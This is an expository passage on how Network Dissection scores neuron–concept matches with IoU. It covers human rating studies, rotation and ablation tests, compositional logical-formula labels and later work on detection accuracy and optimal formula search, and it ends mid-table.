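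If the active area and the concept differ in size, the same IoU can describe very different units. With an IoU of 0.04, activation coverage can be anywhere from 4 to 100 per cent. At 4 per cent, the unit covers all of a small concept but is also active over a much larger area outside it. At 100 per cent, every active pixel lies on the concept, but the concept is 25 times the size of the active area. Distinguishing these cases requires the concept's area as well as the score.

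### Bed or bedroom

Suppose a unit is active on 1,000 of 200,000 counted pixels, or 0.5 per cent. Beds cover 300 pixels, and the unit is active on 100 of them. Images labelled "bedroom" cover 6,000 pixels, and the unit is active on 950 of them. For simplicity, the same images count for both concepts, and all the beds are in bedrooms.

| | "Bed" | "Bedroom" |
|---|---|---|
| Concept's pixels | 300 | 6,000 |
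| Shared pixels | 100 | 950 |
| Activation coverage | 10% | 95% |
| Concept coverage | 33% | 16% |
| Ceiling | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Chance level | 0.0012 | 0.0043 |
| IoU | 0.083 | 0.157 |

"Bedroom" scores nearly twice as high as "bed", even though its maximum possible score is lower. Choosing "bedroom" is defensible, since nearly all of the unit's activity is in bedrooms and only a tenth of it is on beds. Chance overlap barely affects the result. Subtracting the chance levels leaves 0.153 for "bedroom" and 0.082 for "bed".

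Still, the label "bedroom" omits that the unit responds more than twice as readily to beds as to the rest of the room. It is active on 33 per cent of the bed pixels but only 15 per cent of the remaining bedroom pixels (850 of 5,700). "Bed" is also the better match relative to chance, at 72 times its chance level compared with 36 times for "bedroom". If the unit were active on 177 of the bed pixels instead of 100, with the bedroom figures unchanged, "bed" would become the label, although 82 per cent of the active pixels would still lie outside the beds.

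La Rosa and Gilpin rewrite the formula in a way that shows why the wider label wins:

IoU = shared pixels / (active pixels + concept pixels where the unit is inactive)

Their purpose was to speed up the search for formulas, but the same expression works for single labels. Because the active pixels are the same for every candidate, widening a label adds only shared pixels to the top of the fraction and only inactive pixels to the bottom. The score rises if the ratio of added shared pixels to added inactive pixels is higher than the current IoU. Going from "bed" to "bedroom" adds 850 shared pixels and 4,850 inactive ones, a ratio of 0.175. The IoU for "bed" is 0.083, so the score rises.

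The lower a label's IoU, the easier it is for a wider label to beat it. If a label has an IoU of s, widening it raises the score if the unit is active on more than s/(1 + s) of the added area. For a label with an IoU of 0.5, the unit would have to be active on a third of the added area, and few wider labels would meet that condition. For a label at the cut-off of 0.04, the unit has to be active on only 3.8 per cent. A typical area has 0.5 per cent of its pixels active, so a loose association is enough, such as the one between a unit that responds to pillows and everything else in a bedroom. How often this gives real units a scene-level label depends on which concepts the dataset offers and how the activations are spread, so researchers have to measure it.

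## Why the score was trusted, and what a given value shows

Most units match their best label with an IoU of 0.1 or less, so it isn't obvious that the labels mean anything. Bau and colleagues gave evidence that they do by asking people whether the labels fitted and by checking whether a scrambled copy of the same layer would score as well.

### What raters accepted

The rating study used AlexNet trained on Places205, which has 2.4 million photographs in 205 scene categories. For each unit, Bau and colleagues showed Amazon Mechanical Turk workers a word or short phrase and 15 images with the most strongly activating patches highlighted. The workers voted on whether the phrase described most of the patches. Some phrases were Network Dissection's labels and others were descriptions that people had written for the same units, but the workers didn't know which were which.

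| Layer | Units included | Human descriptions accepted | Network Dissection labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The study included a unit only if raters had already agreed with a human description of it, so the percentages don't apply to whole layers. At conv5, 71 per cent of 194 units is 138 units, or 54 per cent of the layer. At conv1, the same calculation gives 21 of 96 units. The selection also favours the human descriptions, because it removes units that people described badly but keeps those that Network Dissection described badly. The real gap between the two may be smaller than the gap in the table.

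Bau and colleagues attribute the poor result at conv1 to Broden having too few colours and textures to describe what the lowest layer responds to. The extended paper by Zhou and colleagues breaks the conv5 results down by category.

| Category at conv5 | Units | Human descriptions accepted | Network Dissection labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 12 | 100% | 67% |
| Texture | 23 | 96% | 39% |
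| Material | 8 | 100% | 75% |
| Part | 16 | 88% | 75% |
| Object | 114 | 90% | 75% |
| Scene | 21 | 81% | 86% |

Textures did worst, with about 9 of 23 labels accepted. This would be expected if the rule about unlabelled images gives textures an unfair advantage, but 23 units are too few to be sure. In one disagreement, people called a conv4 unit a "windows" detector, while the program matched it to "chequered".

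Raters accepted scene labels most often, but they judged only whether a label fitted, not whether a narrower one would fit better. Someone who sees 15 bedrooms with the beds highlighted might accept "bedroom" as well as "bed". The high acceptance rate therefore doesn't show whether IoU gives units scene labels too readily.

The raters also saw only the images that activated a unit most strongly, so they couldn't judge how much of the concept the unit covered. The study supports the labels as descriptions of a unit's strongest responses. It didn't compare IoU with another way of choosing labels, so another score might have produced labels that people liked as much or more.

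### Rotating a layer

At each location, conv5 produces 256 numbers, one per unit. A *rotation* replaces them with 256 new numbers, each a weighted sum of all the old ones. The next layer can undo this mixing exactly, so the rotation changes the individual units without changing how the network classifies any image.

To see why this should affect IoU, suppose one unit is active exactly on cars, another is active exactly on trees, and cars and trees cover equal areas. A channel that adds the two units responds to both. The threshold keeps its total active area the same as each original unit's, so about half of that area falls on cars. The channel's IoU with "car" is therefore 0.5/1.5, or about 0.33, compared with 1 for the original car unit. A random rotation of conv5 mixes 256 units at once, some with negative weights.

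Bau and colleagues used such a rotation to decide between two explanations for interpretable units. Szegedy and colleagues had earlier found no difference between single units and random mixtures of units. If that was right, a rotation would change which concepts appeared in a layer but not how many. If training instead aligned concepts with individual units, a rotation would destroy many of the matches. The rotation reduced the number of unique detectors by 80 per cent, and smaller rotations caused smaller losses.

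In the extended paper, Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two versions of AlexNet, one trained on scenes and one on objects, and the number of detectors fell in both. They also retrained the top layers of a network from scratch, once on the original output of the layers below and once on a rotated version. Accuracy reached 51.9 per cent with the original output and 51.7 per cent with the rotated one. A layer can therefore lose most of its detectors and still be almost as useful for the task, so the number of detectors doesn't measure how good a network is.

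The rotated layer is a good control because the images, masks, threshold and search through 1,197 concepts all stay the same. If the procedure itself created most of the detectors, the rotated channels would have matched about as many concepts. But the experiment doesn't test whether each label is correct, because rotation would also break up a wrong match, such as a bed unit labeled "bedroom". Activation coverage would also fall under rotation, from 1 to 0.5 in the example of cars and trees, so the result supports measuring overlap in general more than IoU in particular.

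Top images alone can be misleading. For the concept "head", Zhou and colleagues show a rotated channel whose top images look highly consistent, but its IoU shows that it is less consistent over the whole dataset.

### Comparing networks by counting detectors

Bau and colleagues describe IoU as an objective score that is "comparable across networks" because Network Dissection selects the same share of each unit's activations and tests every network on the same images and masks. An IoU of 0.1 means the same overlap in any network, but that overlap may be harder to reach when the activation grid is coarse.

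The count of unique detectors summarises a layer in one number, which a program can compute for as many networks as researchers want to compare. In the extended paper, ResNet had the most unique detectors, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Networks trained on scenes had more than networks trained on objects. The paper suggests that this is because a scene contains several objects, so detecting them helps a network recognise the scene.

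Networks trained without human labels, for example by solving image puzzles or predicting the sounds that go with a picture, had many texture detectors but few object detectors. One of these networks, which learned to add colour to grey photographs, had almost no colour detectors. This is reassuring because the network never received colour as input.

The method can also be used to track how a network changes during training. Object and part detectors began to appear in AlexNet after about 10,000 training steps of 256 images each. Zhou and colleagues describe two units that first detected roads and later detected cars and airplanes. Networks trained from different random starting weights ended up with similar numbers of detectors, so the count is fairly repeatable.

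Accuracy alone would not have shown some of these differences. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, significantly lowered the number of detectors, while accuracy was 50.5 per cent with it and about 50.0 per cent without it. However, networks with more object detectors tended to do better when researchers reused their last convolutional layer for a new task.

The count's main weakness is that it depends on the number of units. When Bau and colleagues widened AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units, and also changed the layers after it, they found many more unique detectors, although accuracy was half a percentage point lower. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, didn't add significantly more detectors.

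ResNet-152 has 2,048 units in its last convolutional layer, eight times as many as AlexNet, which may explain part of its lead. Dividing the count by the number of units puts VGG first. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the count might favour large networks, but they prefer it because it reflects how many different concepts a network covers. The ratio can favour small networks, because the number of concepts is limited and a very wide layer will have a low ratio even if it detects all of them.

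### Medical images and automatic masks

Researchers soon applied the method outside everyday photographs. *Towards Semantic Interpretation of Thoracic Disease and COVID-19 Diagnosis Models* examined networks that read chest X-rays, using 14 concepts such as pneumonia and "right lung". The researchers kept the 0.005 activation quantile and the 0.04 cut-off. They trained two networks on the same X-rays but gave positive cases of rare diseases more weight in one. That network was no better at diagnosis, but it had 100 detectors, compared with 65 in the other, so they concluded that the weighting had made it more interpretable.

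Their formula adds up the counts only over X-rays that contain the concept, as *Net2Vec* does, so a unit that responds to any cloudy patch could count as a detector for several diseases. The concept's size also limits the score. For a lung that fills a fifth of the counted area, the IoU can't exceed 0.025 unless the unit is more active in those images than elsewhere.

Natekar, Kori and Krishnamurthi (2019), in *Demystifying Brain Tumor Segmentation Networks*, applied the method to three networks that outline tumours in brain scans. They found filters that matched the whole tumour and others that matched the swelling around it. They set the threshold at the top 1 per cent of activations because this gave the best results visually and in overlap with the annotations. Before scoring, they removed small specks from each neuron mask and kept only the largest connected area inside the brain. These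 steps probably raise the scores, so the scores aren't comparable with those of Bau and colleagues. The scans had no annotations for healthy tissue, so the researchers identified detectors for grey and white matter by eye, although Network Dissection was meant to replace identification by eye.

The original group revised its method in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (*PNAS*, 2020). The threshold became the top 1 per cent of activations, twice the original share. The masks came from a segmentation network trained on ADE20K instead of directly from human annotators, so the researchers could score units on any image, including images that another network had generated. The list grew to 1,825 concepts, partly because they divided objects into top, bottom, left and right halves. In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, which has 512 units, they found detectors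 for 51 objects, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours.

Automatic masks contain mistakes. The segmentation network's mean IoU was 0.234 for objects, 0.288 for parts and 0.542 for materials. If the segmentation network misses a lamp, a unit that correctly marks it gets a lower score. The two networks could also make the same mistake, which would raise the score.

### Is 0.04 too low?

In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Timo Freiesleben objects that Bau and colleagues set the cut-off at 0.04 "without further explication". Bau and colleagues do say that a different cut-off changes the number of detectors in every network but keeps the order of the networks stable. The chest X-ray study likewise treats only comparisons between models as meaningful.

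This is a good reply if the aim is to rank networks, but it doesn't show whether a particular unit with an IoU of 0.045 deserves the label "tree".

For single units, a better defence is that unrelated masks would overlap far less, with an IoU below 0.005 at the original threshold. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (2023) also compared the best labels for units in ResNet-18 with random labels, and the random ones scored notably poorly. But this is a weak test, because Network Dissection picks the best of 1,197 labels, which should easily beat a random one.

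The rotation experiment is a stricter test because it includes this search. After rotation, the layer matched a fifth as many concepts as before. Some random mixtures may really respond more to one concept than to others, so this fraction isn't an error rate. Still, it suggests that passing the cut-off is weaker evidence than the chance level implies. The cut-off is reasonable for counting detectors across a layer, but a label that barely passes it needs other support.

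Freiesleben also notes that only a small fraction of ResNet's units pass even this low cut-off, and that only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit. The proportion of units that pass varies between networks. In the layer that MIT CSAIL lists, 99 of the 256 units pass. He adds that as many as 37 units in ResNet share the label "airplane". This is a strong argument against the idea that a network stores each concept in its own unit, but a weaker one against the narrower claim that some units respond mainly to one kind of thing.

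### Modest overlap in the best examples

Bau and colleagues' project page shows some of the best-matching units in three networks trained on scenes. The table gives the highest IoU shown for each concept.

| Network | House | Dog | Train | Plant | Airplane |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 0.142 | 0.216 | 0.293 | 0.126 | 0.172 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.137 | 0.203 | 0.145 | 0.139 | 0.164 |
| VGG-16 | 0.070 | 0.205 | 0.126 | 0.086 | 0.150 |

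Freiesleben finds these numbers unimpressive, since even the best example reaches only about 0.3. Most of the combined area of the two masks is indeed not shared. But these units weren't trained to trace outlines, and their grids are too coarse to do it well. The segmentation network in the 2020 paper, which did learn from outlines, averaged only 0.234 on objects. The comparison favors the units, because it sets the best few of thousands against an average that includes difficult objects, but it still shows that 0.2 isn't a trivial score.

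A unit with a low IoU can also be quite good at telling whether an object is present. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* tested VGG-16's airplane unit, whose IoU is 0.09, on photographs from ImageNet. The test classified a photograph as an airplane if the unit's highest activation in it was above a fixed value. The unit's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on airplanes and on everything else, was 85.6 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Because the test scores whole photographs, the unit is not penalized for covering only part of an airplane.

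However, balanced accuracy gives airplanes as much weight as all other objects together, even though only two of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are airplanes. If the unit had the same error rate on both groups, and every class had the same number of photographs, it would produce about 84 false alarms for every airplane it found. IoU takes false alarms into account, so the two scores measure different aspects of the unit.

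A relatively high score doesn't guarantee a complete label either. The project page lists unit 759 in one of GoogLeNet's layers as an airplane detector with an IoU of 0.144. According to Zhou and colleagues, the unit responds to jets and to white ellipsoids. Someone who saw only the label and the score wouldn't know about the ellipsoids.

### Concepts without a label

Network Dissection can only label units with concepts from its dataset, Broden. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a unit that detects the corner of a room, which has no label in Broden. They also mention a unit that responds only to the legs of wooden stools. The nearest label might be "chair", but the unit would cover so little of each chair that its IoU would be low, and it might not count as a detector.

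A low score is therefore hard to interpret, because the unit may respond to an incoherent mixture of things or to one thing that nobody annotated. The rating study suggests that the second case is common in early layers, since people found an acceptable description for many units that the program labelled badly.

A missing concept can also produce a misleading label. People described one unit in AlexNet's fourth layer as "horizontal lines", while the program labelled it "crosswalk". Crosswalks contain parallel lines, so the overlap was real, but the label suggests that the unit recognises a feature of streets.

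Nobody disputes that the score can only match neurons to concepts on the list. Bau and colleagues planned to add more concepts to Broden, and the 2020 paper's 1,825 concepts partly address the problem. In specialised fields, however, the list may be very short. The chest X-ray study had 14 concepts, so a unit that responds to anything else can only receive a wrong label or none.

### Does the network use the unit for that concept?

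Freiesleben argues that a unit represents a concept only if it meets two conditions. It must be active when the concept is present, and removing or changing it must affect how the network handles that concept. IoU is evidence only about the first condition. A unit's activation could overlap well with beds even if the unit had no effect on the later layers.

Researchers test the second condition by *ablation*, which means forcing a unit's output to zero and measuring what the network gets wrong. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) removed units one at a time from AlexNet and ResNet-18. In an AlexNet trained on 365 scene classes, removing a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. For more than half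 of the units in the last convolutional layer, removal lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. The largest drop was 50 points, for waterfalls.

These results show that single units matter to particular classes, but they don't show that IoU identifies what those units do. The study also found that removing units with a higher IoU tended to reduce accuracy more on their most affected class, although this relationship was weaker than for *class selectivity*, which measures how much more active a unit is on one class than on the others.

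The researchers then trained a simple model to predict, from a unit's IoU with every concept, which scene class the unit's removal would harm most. On networks it hadn't seen, the model was right for 38.7 per cent of units, compared with about 0.3 per cent for picking one of the 365 classes at random. The full set of IoU scores therefore contains information about a unit's role, though this doesn't show that the single best label does.

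*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* extends the test to groups of units in VGG-16. For each scene class, the researchers ranked all 512 units in the last convolutional layer by how much accuracy fell when they removed each one. The four most important units for "ski resort" detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. The researchers then removed groups of units and tested whether the network could still tell ski resorts from other scenes.

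| Units removed | Ski resort or not (guessing: 50%) | All 365 classes (guessing: 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| the other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The network thus relied mainly on 20 units to recognise ski resorts and hardly needed them for anything else. The pattern held for the other classes. On average, removing a class's 20 most important units reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0 per cent, while removing the other 492 reduced it by only 3.6 percentage points.

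Freiesleben, who discusses the 2018 study, is not convinced by ablation results of this kind. He puts the average loss for a class at about 8 per cent, and infers that removing all 37 of ResNet's airplane units would probably do little harm to its detection of airplanes. That study's results for removing groups of units count against his inference. Removing the five units most important to a class reduced accuracy on that class by about 28 per cent, and removing ten reduced it by more than 40 per cent, while removing random units had a negligible effect.

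In all these group tests, however, the researchers chose units by the damage caused by removing them and read the labels afterwards. The sensible labels on the important units for ski resorts are encouraging, but they don't show that removing every unit labelled "airplane" would stop a network from recognising airplanes.

The 2020 paper comes closer to testing the score itself. In a network that generates pictures of churches, the researchers ranked the units of one layer by their IoU with trees in the generated pictures and removed the top 20. Across 10,000 pictures, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3 per cent. Buildings stayed in place, and the network filled in the walls and windows that trees had hidden.

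In another test, switching on the 20 units with the highest IoU for doors made the network add doors to buildings, but almost never to trees or the sky. In this network, units with a high IoU for a concept helped to produce it. But nearly half of the tree area survived, so other units must also help draw trees.

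## Scoring logical formulas instead of single concepts

One GoogLeNet unit responds to both jets and white ellipsoids, but Network Dissection can give it only one label, "airplane". In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) replaced the single concept with a logical formula, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", but kept the neuron mask, the 0.005 activation quantile and IoU. They combined the masks of the formula's concepts into one mask, then scored it as they would a single concept's mask.

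They applied this to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes. The probing dataset was the ADE20K portion of Broden, with 1,105 concepts (scenes, objects, parts and colours).

### Combining masks

The formulas use three operators, which work pixel by pixel:

- A OR B covers every pixel that has at least one of the two labels.
- A AND B covers only pixels that have both.
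- A AND NOT B covers pixels that have label A but lack label B.

Suppose a unit is active on 100 pixels, and no pixel is labelled both "water" and "river".

| Formula | Pixels covered | Active pixels covered | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| water | 150 | 30 | 30/220 = 0.14 |
| river | 60 | 14 | 14/146 = 0.10 |
| water OR river | 210 | 44 | 44/266 = 0.17 |
| (water OR river) AND blue | 50 | 3 | 3/147 = 0.02 |
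| (water OR river) AND NOT blue | 160 | 41 | 41/219 = 0.19 |

OR adds area to a label. If the label's IoU is s, this raises the score when the unit is active on more than s/(1 + s) of the added area, as with "bed" and "bedroom". AND and AND NOT remove area, which raises the score when the unit is active on less than s/(1 + s) of the removed area. For "water OR river", this threshold is 14 per cent. The unit is active on only 3 of the 50 blue pixels, or 6 per cent, so excluding them raises the score.

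The example is modeled on a real neuron, unit 483, for which Mu and Andreas report an IoU of 0.14 for "water", 0.15 for "water OR river" and 0.16 for "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". Another figure in the same paper lists 0.13 for the final formula, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 deserve some caution.

### Searching for a formula

With 1,105 concepts and three operators, there are about 12 billion formulas of three concepts, too many to score for every unit. Mu and Andreas therefore used *beam search*, which extends only the most promising formulas. The program works as follows:

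1. It scores every single concept and keeps the ten best. These ten are the beam.
2. It extends each formula in the beam with every other concept, using each of the three operators. This produces about 33,000 formulas of two concepts.
3. It scores the new formulas and keeps the ten best as the next beam.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the formulas reach the maximum length, counted in concepts, and returns the one with the highest IoU.

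The program computes about 67,000 scores per unit to find a formula of length 3, instead of 12 billion. However, it can miss the best formula because it never returns to a partial formula it has dropped. It also adds one concept at a time, so it can't join two finished pairs, as in "(table AND white) OR (chair AND black)".

### What the formulas added

The best labels had a mean IoU of 0.059 at length 1, which is ordinary Network Dissection, and 0.099 at length 10, an increase of 68 per cent. The paper shows the mean for length 3 only as a point on a graph, between those two values. If the unit's mask and the formula's mask had equal areas, formulas of length 10 would cover 18 per cent of a unit's active pixels, compared with 11 per cent for single concepts. Some of the increase is probably luck, since the program has far more candidates to pick from when formulas can be longer.

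Mu and Andreas also inspected 128 units and their length-10 formulas by hand. They judged that 88 units (69 per cent) had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and that the other 40 were *polysemantic*, meaning that they responded to at least some unrelated things. The 88 fell into three groups:

| Kind of formula | Units | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Related words | 50 | sink OR bathtub OR toilet |
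| Unrelated words for things that look alike | 28 | cradle OR autobus OR fire escape |
| A narrower version of one concept | 10 | (water OR river) AND NOT blue |

Cradles, buses and fire escapes may all have vertical rails, which Broden doesn't label. A formula can therefore suggest a concept missing from the list, although a person has to recognise it. But someone who expects a theme can often find one, and Mu and Andreas didn't check how many themes they would have found in formulas assigned to the wrong units.

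Mu and Andreas also report that formulas distinguish units better than single labels do. At length 1, only 42 per cent of the labels belonged to just one unit, and 15 units shared the label "pool table". At length 3, 97 per cent of the formulas were unique, and at length 10 all of them were. They take this as a sign of specialisation. However, with billions of formulas available, two units that respond to almost the same things will rarely get exactly the same one. For example, "sink OR toilet OR bathtub" and "sink OR toilet OR countertop" count as different formulas.

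Better evidence comes from using the formulas to predict mistakes. One unit that contributes strongly to the class "swimming hole" responds to water that isn't blue. When Mu and Andreas coloured the water blue, the network changed its answer to "grotto", and so did several other networks. Another unit contributes to "clean room" but also responds to igloos. Pasting an igloo into a corridor changed the answer from "corridor" to "clean room", though only in the network they had studied. Mu and Andreas picked these cases by hand, so they show that a formula can help predict a mistake, but not how often.

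### Sentence pairs instead of pixels

IoU can be computed over any set of items, not just pixels, if we know for each item whether the unit is active and whether the concept is present. Mu and Andreas also studied a network that reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Each unit in the layer they chose produces one number per sentence pair, so its mask has one entry per pair. IoU is then the number of pairs where the unit is active and the formula is true, divided by the number where the unit is active, the formula is true, or both.

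The probing dataset had 10,000 sentence pairs. The concepts recorded whether a given part of speech, or a given word from the 2,000 most common, appeared in the premise or in the hypothesis, and whether the two sentences shared more than 0, 25, 50 or 75 per cent of their words. Mu and Andreas added an operator that replaces a word with any of the five words closest to it in meaning. Outlines and enlargement, which the method uses for images, are not needed for text. *CoSy* (2024), a framework for evaluating textual explanations of neurons, describes the formula method as needing segmentation masks and suiting mainly convolutional units, which is true of its use on images.

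One unit's formula, which had an IoU of 0.465, was mostly "the hypothesis contains 'nobody'". Mu and Andreas took a premise about three women preparing a meal and changed the hypothesis from "The ladies are cooking" to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking". The network wrongly answered that the sentences contradicted each other, as one might have predicted from the formula.

Text scores are not comparable with image scores, because the activation thresholds differ. A text unit counts as active whenever its value is above zero, and Mu and Andreas included only units active on at least 5 per cent of pairs. A formula that is always true has an IoU equal to the fraction of the data on which the unit is active, which could be 0.6 for a text unit but is only 0.005 for an image unit.

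This may explain why unit 473 has an IoU of 0.586, higher than that of the "nobody" unit, even though Mu and Andreas mark its behaviour as "unclear". Its formula requires a noun in the premise and excludes hypotheses with "sleeping", "alone" or "nobody", and most pairs probably meet these conditions.

The image network tended to be right more often when units with a higher IoU were active (a correlation of 0.31 for formulas of length 10), while the text network tended to be right less often (−0.60 for formulas of length 3). Mu and Andreas suggest that a short rule about words is too simple for the text task, so a unit that such a rule describes well is probably relying on a shortcut.

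### Why the best score can't fall

Formulas of up to ten concepts include all formulas of up to three, which include all single concepts. For any unit, the highest IoU in a larger set is therefore at least as high as in a smaller set it contains.

Beam search doesn't examine the whole set, but the result still holds if the program ranks old formulas together with new ones, as Makinwa and colleagues describe. Even if it kept only new formulas, it could usually preserve the score by adding a condition that doesn't change the mask. For example, if no pixel is labelled both "cat" and "dog", "cat AND NOT dog" has the same mask as "cat".

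For example, Network Dissection labels unit 106 in ResNet-18 "bullring", with an IoU of 0.049. As the formula grows, the IoU rises to 0.121, then 0.157, and finally 0.169 for a formula that joins eight sports venues with OR and excludes football fields and railings. The longer label is clearly better here, because the unit responds to sports fields in general and "bullring" is misleading.

The first two added concepts account for 60 per cent of the rise. Further gains are harder because the higher the IoU, the more closely a new concept must match the unit's activity to raise it. When the IoU was 0.049, adding a venue raised the score if the unit was active on more than 4.7 per cent of the area it added, but at 0.157 the threshold was 14 per cent. Mu and Andreas found little improvement beyond length 10 for images, although text scores were still rising past length 30.

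The rise in IoU doesn't show that the longer formula is a better description, because the search would raise IoU, or at worst leave it unchanged, even for a unit with no theme. Choosing a length requires another criterion, such as how much a reader can follow or how well the formula scores on new images.

### Counting images instead of pixels

Makinwa and colleagues objected that Mu and Andreas used IoU both to choose formulas and to judge them. They proposed judging formulas by detection accuracy instead. This measures how often the unit's active area overlaps the described content at all, counting only images that contain that content.

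Suppose bullrings appear in 20 images and the unit overlaps them in 16, so its detection accuracy for "bullring" is 0.8. Pitches appear in 30 other images and the unit overlaps them in 18, so its accuracy for "pitch" is 0.6. "Bullring OR pitch" then scores 34/50, or 0.68, which is lower than "bullring" alone. When two concepts never share an image, the score for joining them with OR is a weighted average of their separate scores, so it can't be higher than the better of the two. It can be higher only if some images contain both concepts, because overlapping either one in those images counts as a detection.

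Makinwa and colleagues compared each unit's single concept with its length-3 formula in four networks. For each score, the table gives the share of units whose formula scored higher and the share whose single concept did.

| Network | Units | IoU higher for formula | Detection accuracy higher for formula | Detection accuracy higher for single concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 99.8% | 43.2% | 56.5% |
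| AlexNet | 256 | 100% | 60.9% | 37.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 99.95% | 45.3% | 53.8% |
| DenseNet-161 | 2,208 | 99.95% | 42.8% | 56.5% |

The results in the IoU column follow almost entirely from the design of the search. The exceptions, about one unit in each of three networks, are presumably ties. Formulas have higher detection accuracy than single concepts for roughly half the units in each network except AlexNet, where they do for about three in five. In ResNet-18, average IoU generally rose and average detection accuracy generally fell as formulas grew from one concept to ten.

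Detection accuracy is also biased, because it doesn't count a unit's activity in images without the concept. A unit that detects every dog and every cat scores 1 for "dog", so adding "OR cat" can't raise the score, even though "dog OR cat" describes the unit much better. If detection accuracy favors the single concept, that therefore doesn't show that the extra concepts were unnecessary.

### Using detection accuracy in the search

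Makinwa and colleagues tested whether detection accuracy was the more informative score by calculating how strongly each score correlated, across units, with ResNet-18's classification accuracy. For each unit, they measured the network's accuracy on the images in which the unit was active and its label was present.

They also changed the search in two ways. In the first version, they used detection accuracy to choose the label from the ten formulas with the highest IoU at each step, and continued the search until detection accuracy stopped improving. This gave 438 of the 512 units a single concept. In the second, they still used IoU to choose the formula, and used detection accuracy only to decide when to stop. This left 245 units with a single concept and gave the rest formulas of various lengths.

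| How the program found the label | Correlation of IoU with network accuracy | Correlation of detection accuracy with network accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single concept, chosen by IoU | 0.04 | 0.58 |
| Length-3 formula, chosen by IoU | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| Formula chosen by detection accuracy | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Formula chosen by IoU, length set by detection accuracy | −0.05 | 0.53 |

When they instead included every image in which the unit was active or the label was present, the gap between the scores was smaller. For length-3 formulas, the correlation was 0.27 for IoU and 0.33 for detection accuracy. Choosing the formula by detection accuracy lowered these correlations to 0.23 and 0.22, while using detection accuracy only to decide when to stop gave 0.20 and 0.34.

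Makinwa and colleagues conclude that detection accuracy works better for judging formulas than for choosing them, and that it is useful for setting their length. With it, researchers don't have to fix one length for all units. For 179 of the 245 units that kept a single concept, they judged that this concept already expressed the common theme of the longer formula.

The correlations are weaker support than they first appear. Using detection accuracy to stop the search gave higher correlations for that score than fixing the formula length at 3, but single concepts gave even higher ones (0.58, and 0.36 when all the images counted). Each method also changes the labels, and therefore the images on which the network's accuracy is measured, so comparing the rows doesn't isolate the effect of the score. A correlation with accuracy also isn't a reliable sign of a good description, since well-described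 units in Mu and Andreas's text network were associated with more mistakes.

### Finding the best possible formula

Beam search drops most formulas early, so nobody knew how far its results were from the highest possible IoU. La Rosa and colleagues had made the search faster in 2023 by estimating overlaps from the extent of each labelled area and using those estimates to skip weak candidates. Their method is guaranteed to find the best formula among those the beam can reach, but not among all formulas.

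La Rosa and Gilpin removed that restriction. Their program works out the highest and lowest IoU that a formula could have before counting its pixels, and discards it if its highest possible score is below a score that another candidate is certain to reach. To get these limits, it separates pixels with exactly one label from pixels with several:

IoU = (I₁ + I₂) / (|M| + E₁ + E₂)

I₁ and I₂ are the active pixels that the formula covers, where those in I₁ have one label and those in I₂ have several. E₁ and E₂ are the inactive pixels that it covers, divided in the same way, and |M| is the unit's active area.

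Separating pixels with one label from those with several is useful because two concepts can't share a pixel that has only one label. OR adds the two concepts' one-label counts, AND removes all one-label pixels, and AND NOT keeps the ones that belong to the first concept. Only the pixels with several labels leave any uncertainty, because the program hasn't yet counted how many of them the two concepts share.

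In slides for the ICML conference in 2026, La Rosa and Gilpin illustrate this with "dog" and "white":

| Locations covered | Dog | White | Dog OR white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active, one label | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Active, several labels | 2 | 2 | 2 to 4 |
| Inactive, one label | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Inactive, several labels | 1 | 1 | 1 to 2 |

Suppose the unit is active at ten locations, at least four of which have several labels. The IoU of "dog OR white" is then at most (1 + 4)/(10 + 2 + 1), or 0.38, and at least (1 + 2)/(10 + 2 + 2), or 0.21. If another formula is certain to reach 0.4, the program can rule out "dog OR white" without combining the masks.

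The program also has to consider how high "dog OR white" could score with more concepts added. It assumes that each addition helps as much as the most favourable concept in the dataset could. The resulting limit is often far too high but never too low, so the program never discards the best formula.

The program first computes the limits quickly from totals over the whole dataset, then refines the promising ones image by image. Suppose "dog" covers five active pixels, all in one image, and "white" covers five, all in another. Based on the totals, "dog AND white" could cover five active pixels, but checking each image separately shows that it covers none.

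On Broden, this took about 96 minutes per unit for ResNet-18, about the same as ordinary beam search with a width of 5. A beam search that used the new limits took two minutes. La Rosa and Gilpin estimate that trying every formula would take 400 million hours, but their expression for the number of formulas gives about 15 billion at length 3. At their assumed 0.005 seconds per formula, trying them all would take about 21,000 hours per unit, which is still impractical.

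### How often beam search missed

La Rosa and Gilpin compared the optimal length-3 formulas with those from beam search. Their slides add a fourth network, EfficientViT. They count a beam-search formula as non-optimal even when it has the same IoU as the optimal one and differs only in how it connects the same concepts. The last column leaves those cases out.

| Network | Formulas counted as non-optimal | Of these, same IoU as the optimum | Share of all formulas with a lower IoU |
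|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 9% | 17% | about 7% |
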